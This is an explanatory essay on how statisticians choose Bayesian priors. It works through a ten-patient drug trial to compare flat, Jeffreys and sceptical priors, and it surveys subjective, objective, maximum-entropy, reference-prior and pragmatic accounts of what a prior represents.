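# Choosing Bayesian priors by usefulness: the pragmatic interpretation of probability in applied statistics

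## What is a prior, and why is choosing one a problem?

Bayesian statistics is a way of drawing conclusions from data that uses probability distributions to describe uncertainty. An analyst who wants to know what share of patients a drug helps starts with a probability distribution over the possible shares, called the prior, and revises it using the trial results. The mathematics of the revision is not disputed, but it does not supply the prior, and statisticians and philosophers have long disagreed about where the prior should come from.

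Formal Bayesian theories treat the prior as representing either what a person believes or what the evidence supports. Under the pragmatic interpretation of probability, the prior is a working assumption that trained analysts choose because they expect it to be useful, and keep only if it performs well.

### Bayes' theorem and a small drug trial

In words, Bayes' theorem is this: to find how probable a hypothesis is after seeing some data, take its probability beforehand, multiply by the probability that the hypothesis gives to those data, and rescale so that the results for all the rival hypotheses sum to 1. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis and D for the data,

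P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D).

P(H) is the prior, P(D | H) the likelihood, and P(H | D) the posterior. Dividing by P(D), the overall probability of the data, rescales the product of the prior and the likelihood. The same rule holds when the hypotheses are values of a continuous quantity, with densities in place of probabilities. The US FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for companies, uses the same terms, defining the prior as the distribution for the model's parameters before the study and the posterior as the distribution after it.

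Suppose ten patients take a new drug and seven respond. Early cancer trials often have this form. *Bayesian Sequential Monitoring of Single-Arm Trials* describes them as having no comparison group and says that investigators compare the drug's response rate with a fixed target, usually based on past experience with the standard treatment. Call the true response rate p. The probability of seven responses and three failures is proportional to p⁷(1 − p)³. This function of p is the likelihood, and it peaks at p = 0.7.

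Statisticians commonly choose the prior from the Beta family, a set of distributions over the numbers between 0 and 1. The density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a + b). Multiplying the prior by the likelihood adds the exponents, so the posterior is also a Beta distribution, Beta(a + 7, b + 3). Three analysts who start from different Beta priors get the following results:

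| Prior | Posterior after 7 responses in 10 | Posterior mean of p | Probability that p is above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), flat | Beta(8, 4) | 0.667 | 0.89 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), Jeffreys' prior | Beta(7.5, 3.5) | 0.682 | 0.90 |
| Beta(10, 10), sceptical | Beta(17, 13) | 0.567 | 0.77 |

The flat prior spreads probability evenly over every value of p. Jeffreys' prior, derived from a formal rule by the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, puts somewhat more weight near 0 and 1. The sceptical prior is concentrated around 0.5 and makes very high response rates improbable. An analyst might choose it when, for example, the standard treatment helps about half of patients and similar new drugs have disappointed. The FDA cites a series of failed trials of closely related drugs as one situation where scepticism about large benefits is natural.

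The gap between 0.667 and 0.567 could matter. A company whose rule is to continue development when the probability that p exceeds 0.5 is at least 0.8 would go ahead on the flat prior and stop on the sceptical one, with the same ten patients in front of it. (Had 700 of 1,000 patients responded, the three means would nearly coincide.)

These priors can be read as imaginary data. Since the posterior is Beta(a + 7, b + 3), a and b enter the calculation exactly as real successes and failures do. Beta(10, 10) acts like twenty earlier patients of whom ten responded. The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the observed rate, weighted by the number of patients on each side, so this prior moves it much closer to 0.5 than the observed rate is: (20 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.7)/30 = 0.567. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (2019) accordingly counts a Beta(a, b) prior as worth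 a + b patients. Trial designers use this equivalence when planning sample sizes. In a calculation in *A Bayesian Treatment Selection Design for Phase II Randomised Cancer Clinical Trials*, replacing flat priors with priors worth ten patients per group lowered the required number from 71 to 60 in one scenario and from 94 to 63 in another.

The number of patients a Beta(a, b) prior is equivalent to depends on the convention. *Bayesian Estimation for Reliability Engineering* treats it as a + b − 2 trials with a − 1 successes, rather than as a + b trials. Counting a + b gives the right weights for the posterior mean, while counting a + b − 2 gives the right weights for the posterior's peak. The two conventions differ on which prior carries no information. The flat prior counts as two patients under the a + b convention and none under the other, and Jeffreys' prior counts as one patient or minus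 one.

### Why the probability axioms do not choose

The rules of probability do not single out one of the three analysts. The axioms require that probabilities are never negative, that the probabilities of all the possibilities sum to 1, and that the probability of a compound claim is the sum of the probabilities of the separate cases in which it holds. These are conditions on how one person's probabilities fit together. The usual argument for them is that someone who violates them can be led to accept bets that are certain to lose money. In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, an investor gives probability 0.75 to the drug beating its target and 0.30 to it failing to. The investor should then be willing to pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the drug succeeds and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it fails. Only one ticket pays out, so the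 investor spends $105, receives $100, and loses $5 whatever happens. Probabilities that obey the axioms prevent such losses, and philosophers call them coherent. All three priors in the table are coherent.

Bayes' theorem does not narrow the choice of prior either, because it carries differences in the prior through to the posterior. If the only two hypotheses are p = 0.7 and p = 0.5, seven responses in ten are about 2.3 times as probable under 0.7 as under 0.5, so every analyst should multiply the odds in favour of 0.7 by 2.3. Two analysts can do this without any mistake in reasoning and still disagree. One who began at even odds ends at 2.3 to 1 in favour of 0.7, while one who began at 10 to 1 against it ends at more than 4 to 1 against.

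Coherent priors can even make an outcome seem less likely after it has been seen many times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that after a hundred black ravens, some coherent priors raise the probability that the next one will be black, and others lower it. Suppose an analyst of the drug trial is certain that exactly ten of the twenty enrolled patients will respond, but has no view about which ten. If seven of the first ten patients respond, only three responders can remain among the other ten, so the analyst's probability that the next patient will respond drops from 0.5 to 0.3. This reasoning is valid, but its conclusion is unreasonable if the analyst had no good grounds for being certain.

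Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, gives the extreme example of irrational Ira, who is certain from the start that the moon is made of green cheese and that goblins control all puppies. Ira is still coherent, because he gives probability 0 to anything that could be true only if one of these claims were false. No evidence logically consistent with these beliefs can change his mind about them, since Bayes' theorem leaves a probability of 1 at 1.

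### Why treating all values as equally likely does not choose either

The oldest remedy is to start from equal probabilities. If a die looks symmetrical and nothing else is known about it, each face gets a probability of 1/6. The general rule, now usually called the principle of indifference, is to give possibilities equal probabilities when there is no more reason to expect one than another. According to *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), equal probabilities as a default appear in Bayes' original work, and Laplace adopted them in 1812. The rule was formerly called the principle of insufficient reason, and its critics include John Maynard Keynes and the statistician Ronald Fisher. For the drug, it seems to lead to the flat prior, Beta(1, 1).

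The trouble with a flat prior is that it is flat on only one scale. Suppose the clinic wants to know whether two patients, treated independently, will both respond. The probability of that is p². A flat prior on p gives a 50% chance that p² is below 0.25, because p² is below 0.25 exactly when p is below 0.5. But an analyst who knows nothing about p knows nothing about p² either, and a flat prior on p² gives a 25% chance that it is below 0.25. The difference persists after data arrive. A flat prior on p² is a Beta(2, 1) prior on p, which affects the posterior mean as if two responses and one failure had been observed before the trial. After seven responses in ten patients, the posterior mean is 9/13, or 0.692, compared with 0.667 under the flat prior on p.

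The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the textbook case of a square whose side is between 1 and 4 centimetres. If each centimetre of length is equally probable, the chance that the side is under 2 centimetres is 1/3. If each square centimetre of area is equally probable, the chance is 3/15. The problem also arises with transformations other than squaring. Statisticians have proposed several neutral priors for a response rate, and *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) shows that each is flat on a different scale. Beta(1, 1) is flat on p, Jeffreys' prior is flat on an arcsine transformation of p, and a prior named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane is flat on the logarithm of the odds. Haldane's prior is the limit of Beta(a, b) as a and b shrink to zero, and it is not strictly a probability distribution because its total is infinite. It gives the trial a posterior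 mean of exactly 0.7. The FDA's guidance does not prefer any one approach, and it warns companies that a prior that looks neutral about one quantity may imply something they did not intend about another.

In 2010 the philosopher Roger White set out a reply in defence of the principle. The principle applies only when one judges that the evidence favours no possibility over another. Deriving the contradiction requires two such judgements, one about lengths and one about areas, and White argues that these conflict with each other before any probabilities are assigned. If so, at least one of them is mistaken, and the fault is not in the principle. This may well clear the principle of inconsistency, but the analyst still has to decide, without help from the principle, whether the evidence is neutral about p, p² or the log odds.

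Beddor thinks a further difficulty is more fundamental. In some possible worlds, past cases are no guide to future ones, and someone who spreads probability evenly over all possible worlds learns nothing about future cases from past ones. In the drug trial, for example, there are 2,048 possible sequences of response and non-response for eleven patients. Suppose the analyst gives each sequence the same probability and then observes the first ten patients. Whatever the results, two equally probable sequences remain, one in which the eleventh patient responds and one in which that patient does not. The chance that the eleventh patient responds is therefore 1/2, whether seven of the first ten responded or all ten did. The flat prior on p gives a chance of 0.667 after seven responses. So when analysts treat all possibilities alike, whether they can learn from the data depends on how they list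 the possibilities.

### The problem of priors, and two claims about it

The problem of priors is the question of what, if anything, makes one prior right when several satisfy the probability axioms. It matters because defensible priors can differ substantially, as the three in the table above do for a trial of ten people.

Some statisticians choose a prior without asking which one truly expresses ignorance. *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) acknowledges that a uniform density is far from representing ignorance but says it may still be a reasonable choice in many cases. The forensic tutorial finds three neutral priors and chooses one by examining how each affects the final result.

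Responses like these suggest a pragmatic view of choosing priors, in which two claims are easily confused. The first is the descriptive claim that practitioners choose priors by judging their usefulness, and the second is the normative claim that they are right to do so.

The evidence for the descriptive claim is decent but patchy. Mikkola and colleagues, who study how to turn experts' knowledge into priors, write that practitioners often use "rather ad hoc procedures", building on personal expertise and experience. For *Prior Setting in Practice*, Sarma and Kay (2020) asked 50 researchers to set priors for a psychology experiment in which people inflate a virtual balloon by up to 128 pumps, and interviewed nine of them afterwards. For the typical number of pumps, 22 aimed at a weakly informative prior, one that excludes absurd values but deliberately leaves out much of what is known. They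 explained their choices by what the prior would do, such as keeping the model away from impossible counts, and 15 of them succeeded in putting less than 5% of the probability above 128 pumps. Yet when 26 of the researchers tried to set a weakly informative prior for the difference between two groups of players, their choices ranged from the narrowest setting the software offered to the widest, which shows that people who share an aim, and even a name for it, can end up with very different priors. The respondents were volunteers, recruited largely through Twitter, working on someone else's experiment, so the figures are weak evidence of how common the practice is.

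It is harder to tell why investigators in clinical trials choose their priors. *Bayesian analysis in confirmatory clinical trials* (Turner, Tweed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 large trials that reported Bayesian primary analyses between 2019 and 2024. Of the 57 that described their priors clearly enough, 75% used only vague or weakly informative priors, and the investigators rarely justified choosing a vague prior. They may have relied on expert judgement, but they may equally have followed habit or copied the last protocol, and copying a default is not a meaningful judgement about usefulness.

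No survey could establish the normative claim, since a whole profession can share a bad habit. It is also not always obvious which choices support the claim. For example, an analyst might adopt Beta(10, 10) because earlier drugs of the same type failed. A pragmatist would say the analyst chose an assumption that guards against false hope from ten patients, while a formal Bayesian would say the prior reports what the earlier failures support. Both accounts fit the same prior and the same answer, 0.567. They lead to different priors only when what would be useful to assume differs from what the evidence supports.

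## What do Bayesian theories say a prior represents?

A formal Bayesian who says that the sceptical prior reflects the failures of earlier drugs is treating a probability as a representation of reality. Theories differ over which part of reality it represents. In some, it is a physical fact, such as the chance that a uranium atom will decay in the next ten minutes or how often a coin lands heads. In others, it is the strength of a particular person's belief, or the support that a body of evidence gives a claim, regardless of what anyone believes.

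*Varieties of Bayesianism*, Weisberg's survey of the philosophical theories, leaves chances and frequencies out of its classification. They matter a great deal as data, but they are not a theory of how to reason. For most Bayesians, then, a probability represents a state of knowledge about the world. In the drug trial, the response rate p may well be a physical frequency, but the prior over p represents what the analyst knows about it. A Beta(1, 1) prior means that the analyst does not know the response rate, not that the rate itself varies between 0 and 1.

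The physicist E. T. Jaynes coined the term "mind projection fallacy" for the mistake of treating one's uncertainty about a thing as a property of the thing itself. *Probability is in the Mind*, an essay on the fallacy, gives the standard example of a coin that someone knows is biased, but not in which direction or by how much. The sensible probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5, even though the coin's physical tendency to land heads cannot be 0.5. A robot that watched the toss closely enough might assign heads a probability of 0.9, and neither probability would be a mistake about the coin.

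Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who did most to develop the subjective theory, made the same point more forcefully. His 1974 preface, which Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)* reprints with notes, states that "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" and compares belief in objective probabilities to belief in phlogiston and witches. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"*, says readers often mistake this for a rejection of probability altogether. De Finetti denied only that nature contains probabilities in the way it contains masses and temperatures.

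De Finetti thought that two reasonable people with the same information may hold different probabilities. Jaynes, according to Costa, thought that they should agree, at least ideally. The subjective and objective schools of Bayesian statistics disagree on this same point.

### Belief measured by bets

Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and de Finetti in Italy arrived at the subjective theory independently in the late 1920s. Both needed a way to measure belief. Ramsey rejected introspection because people have almost no feeling about the things they believe most firmly, and he proposed measuring how far a person is prepared to act on a belief. Betting is convenient for this because the odds a person accepts put a number on the belief.

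In *The subjective theory*, Gillies describes how to measure a person's degree of belief that an event will happen. The person names a price q for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. An opponent then decides whether the person must buy or sell tickets at that price, and how many. The person would name a low price if they knew they would be buying, or a high one if they knew they would be selling. Since they don't know which, they do best to name the price they think is fair, and that price is their degree of belief.

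Suppose the person names a price of 0.60 for a ticket on rain tomorrow and 0.60 for a ticket on no rain. The opponent can sell them both tickets for 1.20, and they will collect only 1 whatever the weather. If they had named 0.40 for each, the opponent could have bought both for 0.80 and collected 1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and the person can avoid one here only by naming prices that sum to 1. Suppose the prices are 0.60 for rain and 0.40 for no rain, and the opponent sells the person S tickets on rain and T tickets on no rain, where a negative number means that the opponent buys. The opponent gains 0.4 × (T − S) if it rains and 0.6 × (S − T) if it does not. These gains have opposite signs or are both zero, so the opponent cannot profit in both cases.

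The Dutch book argument also covers conditional probabilities, on which Bayes' theorem depends. An investor gives 0.5 to a trial succeeding and 0.8 to the drug winning approval if the trial succeeds, but only 0.3 to both happening, rather than the product, 0.4. The 0.8 is the price of a conditional ticket, which is refunded if the trial fails. An opponent buys a ticket on both events from the investor for 0.30, then sells the investor the conditional ticket for 0.80 and a ticket paying 0.80 on trial success for 0.40. The investor loses 0.10 whether the trial fails, succeeds without approval, or succeeds with it. Ramsey and de Finetti showed that prices are safe from a Dutch book if and only if they obey the probability axioms.

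Bets measure degrees of belief imperfectly, since a person may name a low price out of caution or a high one to show off. The American statistician Leonard Savage, building on an idea of Ramsey's, started instead from preferences of every kind. If a person's preferences among uncertain prospects satisfy certain conditions, there is exactly one set of probabilities, together with a scale of values, on which the person always prefers the prospect with the higher expected value. As Weisberg explains, real people habitually break these conditions. Savage defended the conditions as a description of how people ought to choose. He may be right, but this leaves unclear what degrees of belief an actual, inconsistent person has.

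### A prior from judgements about patients

Nobody observes the response rate p, only whether each patient responds, so a bet on the exact value of p could never be settled. A theory that measures belief by bets can still account for a prior on p, because de Finetti's theorem derives that prior from judgements about patients' responses alone.

Suppose an analyst thinks that the order of the patients carries no information, so that any two sequences with the same number of responses are equally probable, however many patients there are. De Finetti's word for such a sequence is exchangeable. The theorem states that there is then exactly one distribution F over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that every particular sequence of n patients with k responses has probability

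P(sequence) = ∫ p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) dF(p), with the integral running from 0 to 1.

The right-hand side is the calculation of someone who believes in a fixed but unknown response rate p, has the prior F over it, and treats patients as independent once p is given. The analyst need not believe in any such rate. Judging the order irrelevant is enough to make the analyst's probabilities identical to those of a person who does. De Finetti's preface, in the part reprinted in Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part IV)*, calls the theorem a bridge between the subjective approach and the older frequency view. (The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, who wrote the notes, confesses that the equation seems to state the obvious. To someone already comfortable with priors on p, it nearly does.)

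The theorem replaces a question about an unobservable quantity with questions about patients. An analyst who thinks that, for every n, all totals from 0 to n responders are equally likely has thereby adopted the flat prior. The analyst who gave all 2,048 sequences of eleven patients the same probability had in effect put all the prior probability on p = 0.5, and so learned nothing about the eleventh patient from the first ten results. The theorem requires the judgement of exchangeability to extend to an unlimited number of patients. Someone certain that exactly ten of twenty patients will respond may regard the order as irrelevant, but no prior on p reproduces those probabilities.

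### How far coherence goes

None of this tells the analyst which exchangeable probabilities to have, and it gives no grounds for faulting irrational Ira. Subjectivists make several replies.

According to Gillies, the latitude in choosing a prior is a virtue. The paradoxes of the principle of indifference arise only for someone who thinks there must be one correct starting point. If one analyst has a flat prior on p and another has a flat prior on p², they simply hold different opinions, which is not a contradiction. The particle physicist D'Agostini denies that subjective means arbitrary, arguing in *Overcoming priors anxiety* that a person who must stand ready to bet at the stated odds has every reason to state them honestly. A third reply is that two people who agree on exchangeability, and whose priors do not exclude any range of values of p, will come to agree closely about p as data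 from more patients accumulate.

The convergence of opinions as data accumulate helps little in a trial of ten patients, where the choice of prior matters most. Asking people to bet on their priors discourages insincere ones, but someone can sincerely hold a foolish prior and bet on it. The subjectivist must therefore hold that rationality requires only that a prior be consistent, and that whatever else is wrong with Ira is not a failure of reasoning. Many Bayesians cannot accept that, which is the main reason the objective school exists.

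A separate objection is that people do not have exact distributions in their heads. Weisberg could say only that the probability of snow in Toronto the next day was more than 0.05 and no more than 0.5. An analyst who chooses a Beta(10, 10) prior would struggle to explain why it was not Beta(9, 11). One response is to replace the single prior with a set of priors and accept vaguer conclusions. De Finetti instead admitted that the exact number is artificial, but argued that doing mathematics with measured quantities requires pretending they have precise values, and that "this fiction is very fruitful, as everybody knows". The result is then no more precise than the opinions that went into it. Ramsey also moved away from treating probabilities as something to be found in the head. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he interpreted the axioms as a consistency condition on the theory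 that people act to maximise expected utility.

De Finetti in effect concedes that, although the belief may be real, the analyst writes it as one precise distribution because doing so is useful. So even in the strictest subjective theory, part of what the analyst writes down does not represent anyone's state of mind.

### Jeffreys' rule

The idea that evidence alone fixes a probability is older than the subjective theory. John Maynard Keynes held that there are logical relations of partial support between propositions, and that people can perceive them. Ramsey replied that he could not perceive them, and suspected that nobody else could either, since people agreed so little about what they were. Rudolf Carnap later tried to derive the relation from the structure of a simple language, but found a family of candidates indexed by a number λ. For the eleventh patient, his formula gives a probability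 of (7 + λ/2)/(10 + λ). Setting λ to 1, 2 and 20 gives 0.682, 0.667 and 0.567, which are the posterior means from the Jeffreys, flat and sceptical priors, so choosing among these values of λ amounts to choosing among those priors.

Harold Jeffreys's rule constructs the prior from the statistical model, not from how strongly the evidence supports each parameter value. It uses Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data can distinguish a parameter value from nearby values.

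For one patient, let x be 1 for a response and 0 for none. The logarithm of the likelihood is x log p + (1 − x) log(1 − p). Its second derivative with respect to p, which describes how sharply the curve bends, is −x/p² − (1 − x)/(1 − p)². Fisher information is the average of this quantity, with the sign reversed, over the data expected when the true rate is p. Since x is then p on average,

i(p) = p/p² + (1 − p)/(1 − p)² = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p)).

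Jeffreys' rule makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which here gives p^(−1/2) × (1 − p)^(−1/2), or Beta(0.5, 0.5). Ten patients carry ten times the information of one at every value of p, so the number of patients doesn't change the prior. The information from one patient is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 11 at p = 0.9, so the prior gives more weight to values near 0 and 1.

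The square root ensures that the clinic gets the same prior whether it applies the rule to p or to θ = p². The information about θ is i(p) × (dp/dθ)², so its square root is √i(p) × dp/dθ, which is also what calculus gives when converting a density for p into a density for θ. On either scale, the chance that p² is below 0.25 is 50%, whereas flat priors on p and p² give different chances.

A drawback of Jeffreys' rule is that the prior depends on the design of the experiment. Suppose the investigators had planned to continue until the third failure, instead of fixing the number of patients at ten, and the third failure came at the tenth patient. The likelihood is still proportional to p⁷(1 − p)³, but the Fisher information is 3/(p(1 − p)²), because a higher response rate means a longer trial. Jeffreys' rule then gives a prior proportional to p^(−1/2) × (1 − p)^(−1), and the posterior becomes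 Beta(7.5, 3). Its mean is 0.714, compared with 0.682 for the trial of fixed size, and the probability that p exceeds 0.5 rises from 0.90 to 0.93.

The differences are small but awkward in principle. The investigators knew the same things about the drug before the trial under both plans, so a prior that represents their knowledge should not change with the stopping rule. Defenders of priors that depend on the stopping rule answer that they never meant to describe anyone's knowledge of the drug. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The formal definition of reference priors*, describe the aim as a prior that is non-informative for a specified model, and a trial with a different stopping rule has a different model. This answer is consistent, and it means that the prior represents something about the experiment as well as the evidence.

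### The maximum entropy rule

Jaynes' own rule, which he proposed in the 1950s, is for cases where the analyst knows something definite but not enough to fix a distribution. It borrows entropy from information theory as a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ).

Entropy is zero when one possibility is certain and greatest when all are equally probable. The rule is to choose the distribution with the greatest entropy among all those that agree with what is known. Any other choice would be more concentrated than the known facts justify.

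Suppose the known fact is that some quantity f, which takes the value fᵢ in case i, has a certain average. Maximising H under this constraint, with the probabilities also summing to 1, is a standard exercise in calculus. The method of Lagrange multipliers requires that −log pᵢ − 1 − μ − λfᵢ = 0 for every i, where μ and λ are constants that enforce the two constraints. Solving for pᵢ gives

pᵢ = exp(−λfᵢ)/Z,

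where Z is the sum of the exponentials and λ takes whatever value produces the right average. Each step up in f multiplies the probability by the same factor.

A clinic might grade side effects as 0, 1 or 2 and know only that the average grade is 0.5. Many distributions fit that average. For example, half the patients could have grade 0 and half grade 1, or three quarters could have grade 0 and the rest grade 2. The maximum entropy rule gives an exponential distribution with probabilities of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116, each about 0.43 times the one before. This leaves all three grades possible, whereas the two alternatives above each rule one out without evidence. When the analyst knows only the list of possibilities, the rule gives them equal probabilities, so the principle of indifference is a special case of it.

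Maximum entropy also shares the principle of indifference's trouble with continuous quantities. Maximising entropy on the scale of p gives a flat prior on p, while doing so on the scale of p² gives a flat prior on p², which is a different distribution. Jaynes responded by measuring entropy relative to a baseline density, which he looked for in the symmetries of the problem. This works well when there is a compelling symmetry, but otherwise choosing the baseline raises the same problem as choosing a prior.

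The maximum entropy rule also doesn't specify where the constraint comes from. A clinic that has graded forty patients knows their average grade, but treating that as the exact average for all patients assumes more knowledge than the clinic has. Shannon's formula for H is also only one measure of spread, and maximizing a different one gives different probabilities for the same loaded die.

### Reference priors

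The Spanish statistician José Bernardo proposed in 1979 to define a non-informative prior by what it allows the data to do. If the prior says little, the data should change it a lot. For a parameter θ and data x, the expected change is

I = E[log(posterior density of θ / prior density of θ)],

where the average is over the values of θ that the prior allows and the data that each would produce. *Reference priors for high energy physics* (2010) has a plain gloss on this: the further apart one expects the posterior and prior to be, the more information one expects from the observation. The reference prior is, roughly, the one that makes this quantity as large as possible.

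Choosing the prior that maximises the expected information from a fixed number of observations can produce a prior that doesn't represent ignorance. Consider a drug trial with one patient, where p is the probability that the drug works. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The expected information from the trial is 0.28 bits with a flat prior on p and 0.44 bits with Jeffreys' prior. It is a full bit with a prior that gives probability 1/2 to p = 0 and 1/2 to p = 1, because the patient's result then reveals p. As a statement of ignorance about a drug, that prior is absurd, since it assumes that the drug works for everybody or for nobody. The problem is general. *Objective Priors* (2011), an introduction to the subject, attributes to Berger and Bernardo the result that maximising for a fixed number of observations can produce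 a prior concentrated on finitely many points.

Bernardo's solution was to imagine repeating the whole experiment endlessly. This would reveal θ completely, so the information expected from it measures all the information missing at the start. The reference prior maximises this missing information. For a model with one continuous parameter, under standard regularity conditions, the reference prior is Jeffreys' prior. Two different lines of reasoning lead to Beta(0.5, 0.5) for the trial with a fixed number of patients, and their agreement is perhaps the best argument for that prior.

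### Where the formal rules conflict

The agreement ends when a model has several unknowns. D'Agostini describes measuring the size of a page twice and getting readings 0.3 millimetres apart. Both the true size μ and the typical error σ are unknown. Jeffreys' rule, applied to the two together, gives a prior proportional to 1/σ². Jeffreys disliked the results of the joint rule in problems like this one and treated the two parameters separately, which gives 1/σ. Bernardo's school also arrives at 1/σ by taking parameters one at a time, to avoid known paradoxes, but the analyst must first rank the parameters by importance.

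With only two readings, the prior 1/σ yields a 99.9% interval that extends about 9.5 centimetres either side of the average reading, while 1/σ² yields one that extends about 3.4 millimetres. D'Agostini remarks that any carpenter would laugh at the wider interval. Anyone who uses a ruler knows that its errors are neither a thousandth of a millimetre nor ten centimetres, but neither prior reflects this. D'Agostini would use a distribution for σ centred near 1 millimetre, in which 0.5 or 2 millimetres would be unsurprising and 0.2 or 4 millimetres just possible.

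The priors 1/σ and 1/σ² have infinite totals, like Haldane's prior for a response rate. Statisticians call such priors improper, and they are sometimes harmless but sometimes ruin the analysis. D'Agostini gives the example of physicists who look for a rare event and observe none. If their prior on the expected number of events λ is proportional to 1/λ, the posterior also has an infinite total, and they can set no upper limit on λ however long the experiment ran. A flat prior on λ gives a 95% probability that λ is below 3.

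Objective Bayesians reply that real parameters are bounded, but the bounds are often large and hard to state, so an improper prior is acceptable if it gives nearly the same answer as a proper prior on any sufficiently large range. Berger and colleagues made this condition precise and found that it is not enough for the approximation to hold for each possible data set separately. In their example, which comes from Fraser, Monette and Ng, θ is an unknown whole number, and the observation x is 2θ, 2θ + 1, or half of θ rounded down, each with probability 1/3. If θ is 10, x is 20, 21 or 5.

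If x is 20, θ must be 10, 40 or 41. A flat prior over all the whole numbers makes the three equally probable, so it gives probability 2/3 to the pair 40 and 41, and likewise to the two larger candidates for any other x. But the true value is one of those two only when x came from halving, which happens one time in three. The flat prior therefore leads to statements of 67% confidence that are right 33% of the time, whatever θ is. A prior proportional to 1/θ, which is also improper, does not have this fault.

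Berger and colleagues therefore admit an improper prior only if the approximation is good on average over the data the model could produce. They acknowledge that some Bayesians will find it odd to average over data that nobody observed, since a posterior is meant to condition on the data at hand. Their reason is that "repeated use of the prior with that model will be successful in practice". This justifies the prior by its performance, and that justification would hold even if the prior matched no one's knowledge of θ.

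## What does it mean to choose a prior for its usefulness?

Berger and colleagues apply a formal rule first and then check how the resulting prior performs, whereas a pragmatist about priors starts with performance. The prior is a working assumption for a particular task, so it need not represent what the analyst believes or how strongly the evidence supports each value. Evidence still matters as a guide to what will work, because a prior that ignores what people know about a drug will seldom be useful.

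This position's precursors and defenders accept different parts of it, and few accept all of it. They disagree most about whether a probability is still a degree of belief when usefulness has influenced the choice of prior.

### Useful habits and the cost of thinking

Ramsey thought a person's beliefs should be reasonable as well as coherent. In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, he judged whether opinions were reasonable by the mental habits that produce them. He thought a good habit helps in discovering truth or in "entertaining such degrees of belief as will be most useful" (quoted in Tang, 2025, *Ramsey's Reliabilism*). Ramsey called this "a kind of pragmatism".

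Ramsey imagines a person who always reacts in the same way to yellow toadstools. He says this person's degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome should equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. A short calculation shows why that number is the useful one. Suppose that eating a wholesome toadstool has value 1, eating an unwholesome one has value −c, and not eating has value 0. Someone with degree of belief b that the toadstool is unwholesome will eat it if 1 − b is greater than b × c, which means b is below 1/(1 + c). If the true proportion is f, eating is better on average than not eating exactly when f is below 1/(1 + c). A person with b = f therefore makes the better choice whatever c is, while a person with any other b makes the worse choice for some values of c.

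For Ramsey, then, a useful degree of belief is still a belief, but one that matches a frequency. Tang objects to any account that requires only this match. A forecaster who knows that it rains in Bali on 70% of days, and who forecasts a 70% chance of rain every day whatever the sky looks like, matches the frequency perfectly but is not very useful. Tang would tie the probability to all the grounds a person has, so a forecaster who can see monsoon clouds must take them into account.

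I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on German ciphers, also took into account the effort that thinking requires. His letter to a statistics journal, *46656 Varieties of Bayesians* (1971), jokingly sorts Bayesians by their answers to eleven questions. The first is whether they accept "type II rationality", the recommendation to "maximize expected utility allowing for the cost of theorizing". Someone who accepts it may knowingly use a crude method when a better one would take more effort than it is worth.

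Good's wartime codebreaking is an example. The codebreakers measured evidence in decibans, where the score is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the data's probabilities under two hypotheses. Seven responses in ten favour a response rate of 0.7 over 0.5 by a factor of about 2.28, which is 3.6 decibans to one decimal place. In the interview *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, Good recalls proposing that they score in whole half-decibans instead. The score above then becomes 7, which corresponds to a ratio of 2.24. Most scores shrank to a single digit, little information was lost, and Good reckoned that the change saved half the time the work took.

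Good applied the same reasoning to probabilities themselves. He thought that people can really make only rough comparisons of probability, but he often wrote down sharp numbers for simplicity. *The Covenant of Reason* (1997) traces his willingness to mix Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods to the same source, the extreme demands of applying the Bayesian ideal. So an analyst who settles on Beta(10, 10) after an hour, when a month of self-examination might have produced Beta(9, 11), can be rational in Good's sense. But for Good the chosen prior was still a rough statement of opinion. He even thought it "mentally healthy" to regard one's own probabilities as estimates of the true degree of support, without being sure that such a thing exists.

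The recommendation is hard to make exact. To know when to stop thinking about a prior, an analyst must estimate what more thinking would gain, and making that estimate also takes thought. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a paper on the design of artificial agents, expresses doubt that type II rationality can be made precise in a way that adequately reflects the importance of computation. Statisticians mostly end the regress by relying on their experience of which refinements have mattered before.

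### False models that work

George Box, another British statistician, wrote the best-known sentence in this area, "all models are wrong, but some are useful". SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025) finds it in a paper he wrote for a 1978 conference. The web page *All models are wrong, but some are useful* (2024) reproduces the passage, which discusses the ideal gas law, PV = nRT. No real gas obeys the law exactly, but it is often a good approximation, and its form is informative because it comes from a physical picture of how gas molecules behave. Box concluded that there is no need to ask whether such a model is true, only whether it is "illuminating and useful".

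The statistician Thad Tarpey thinks Box conceded too much. In a 2009 talk, he describes a model as a means of extracting information from data (the abstract appears in *All Models are Right, Most are Useless*, a 2012 post on Andrew Gelman's blog). He considers a model useless if its approximation is poor or misleading, but he thinks calling it wrong assumes it was meant to be the whole truth.

Neither remark is about priors. The gas law describes gases, and we can measure how far a gas departs from it. It is less obvious what a prior for a response rate describes, or what would make it nearly right. Robert Kass, an American statistician who analyses recordings from nerve cells, resolved this by treating the prior as one more part of the model.

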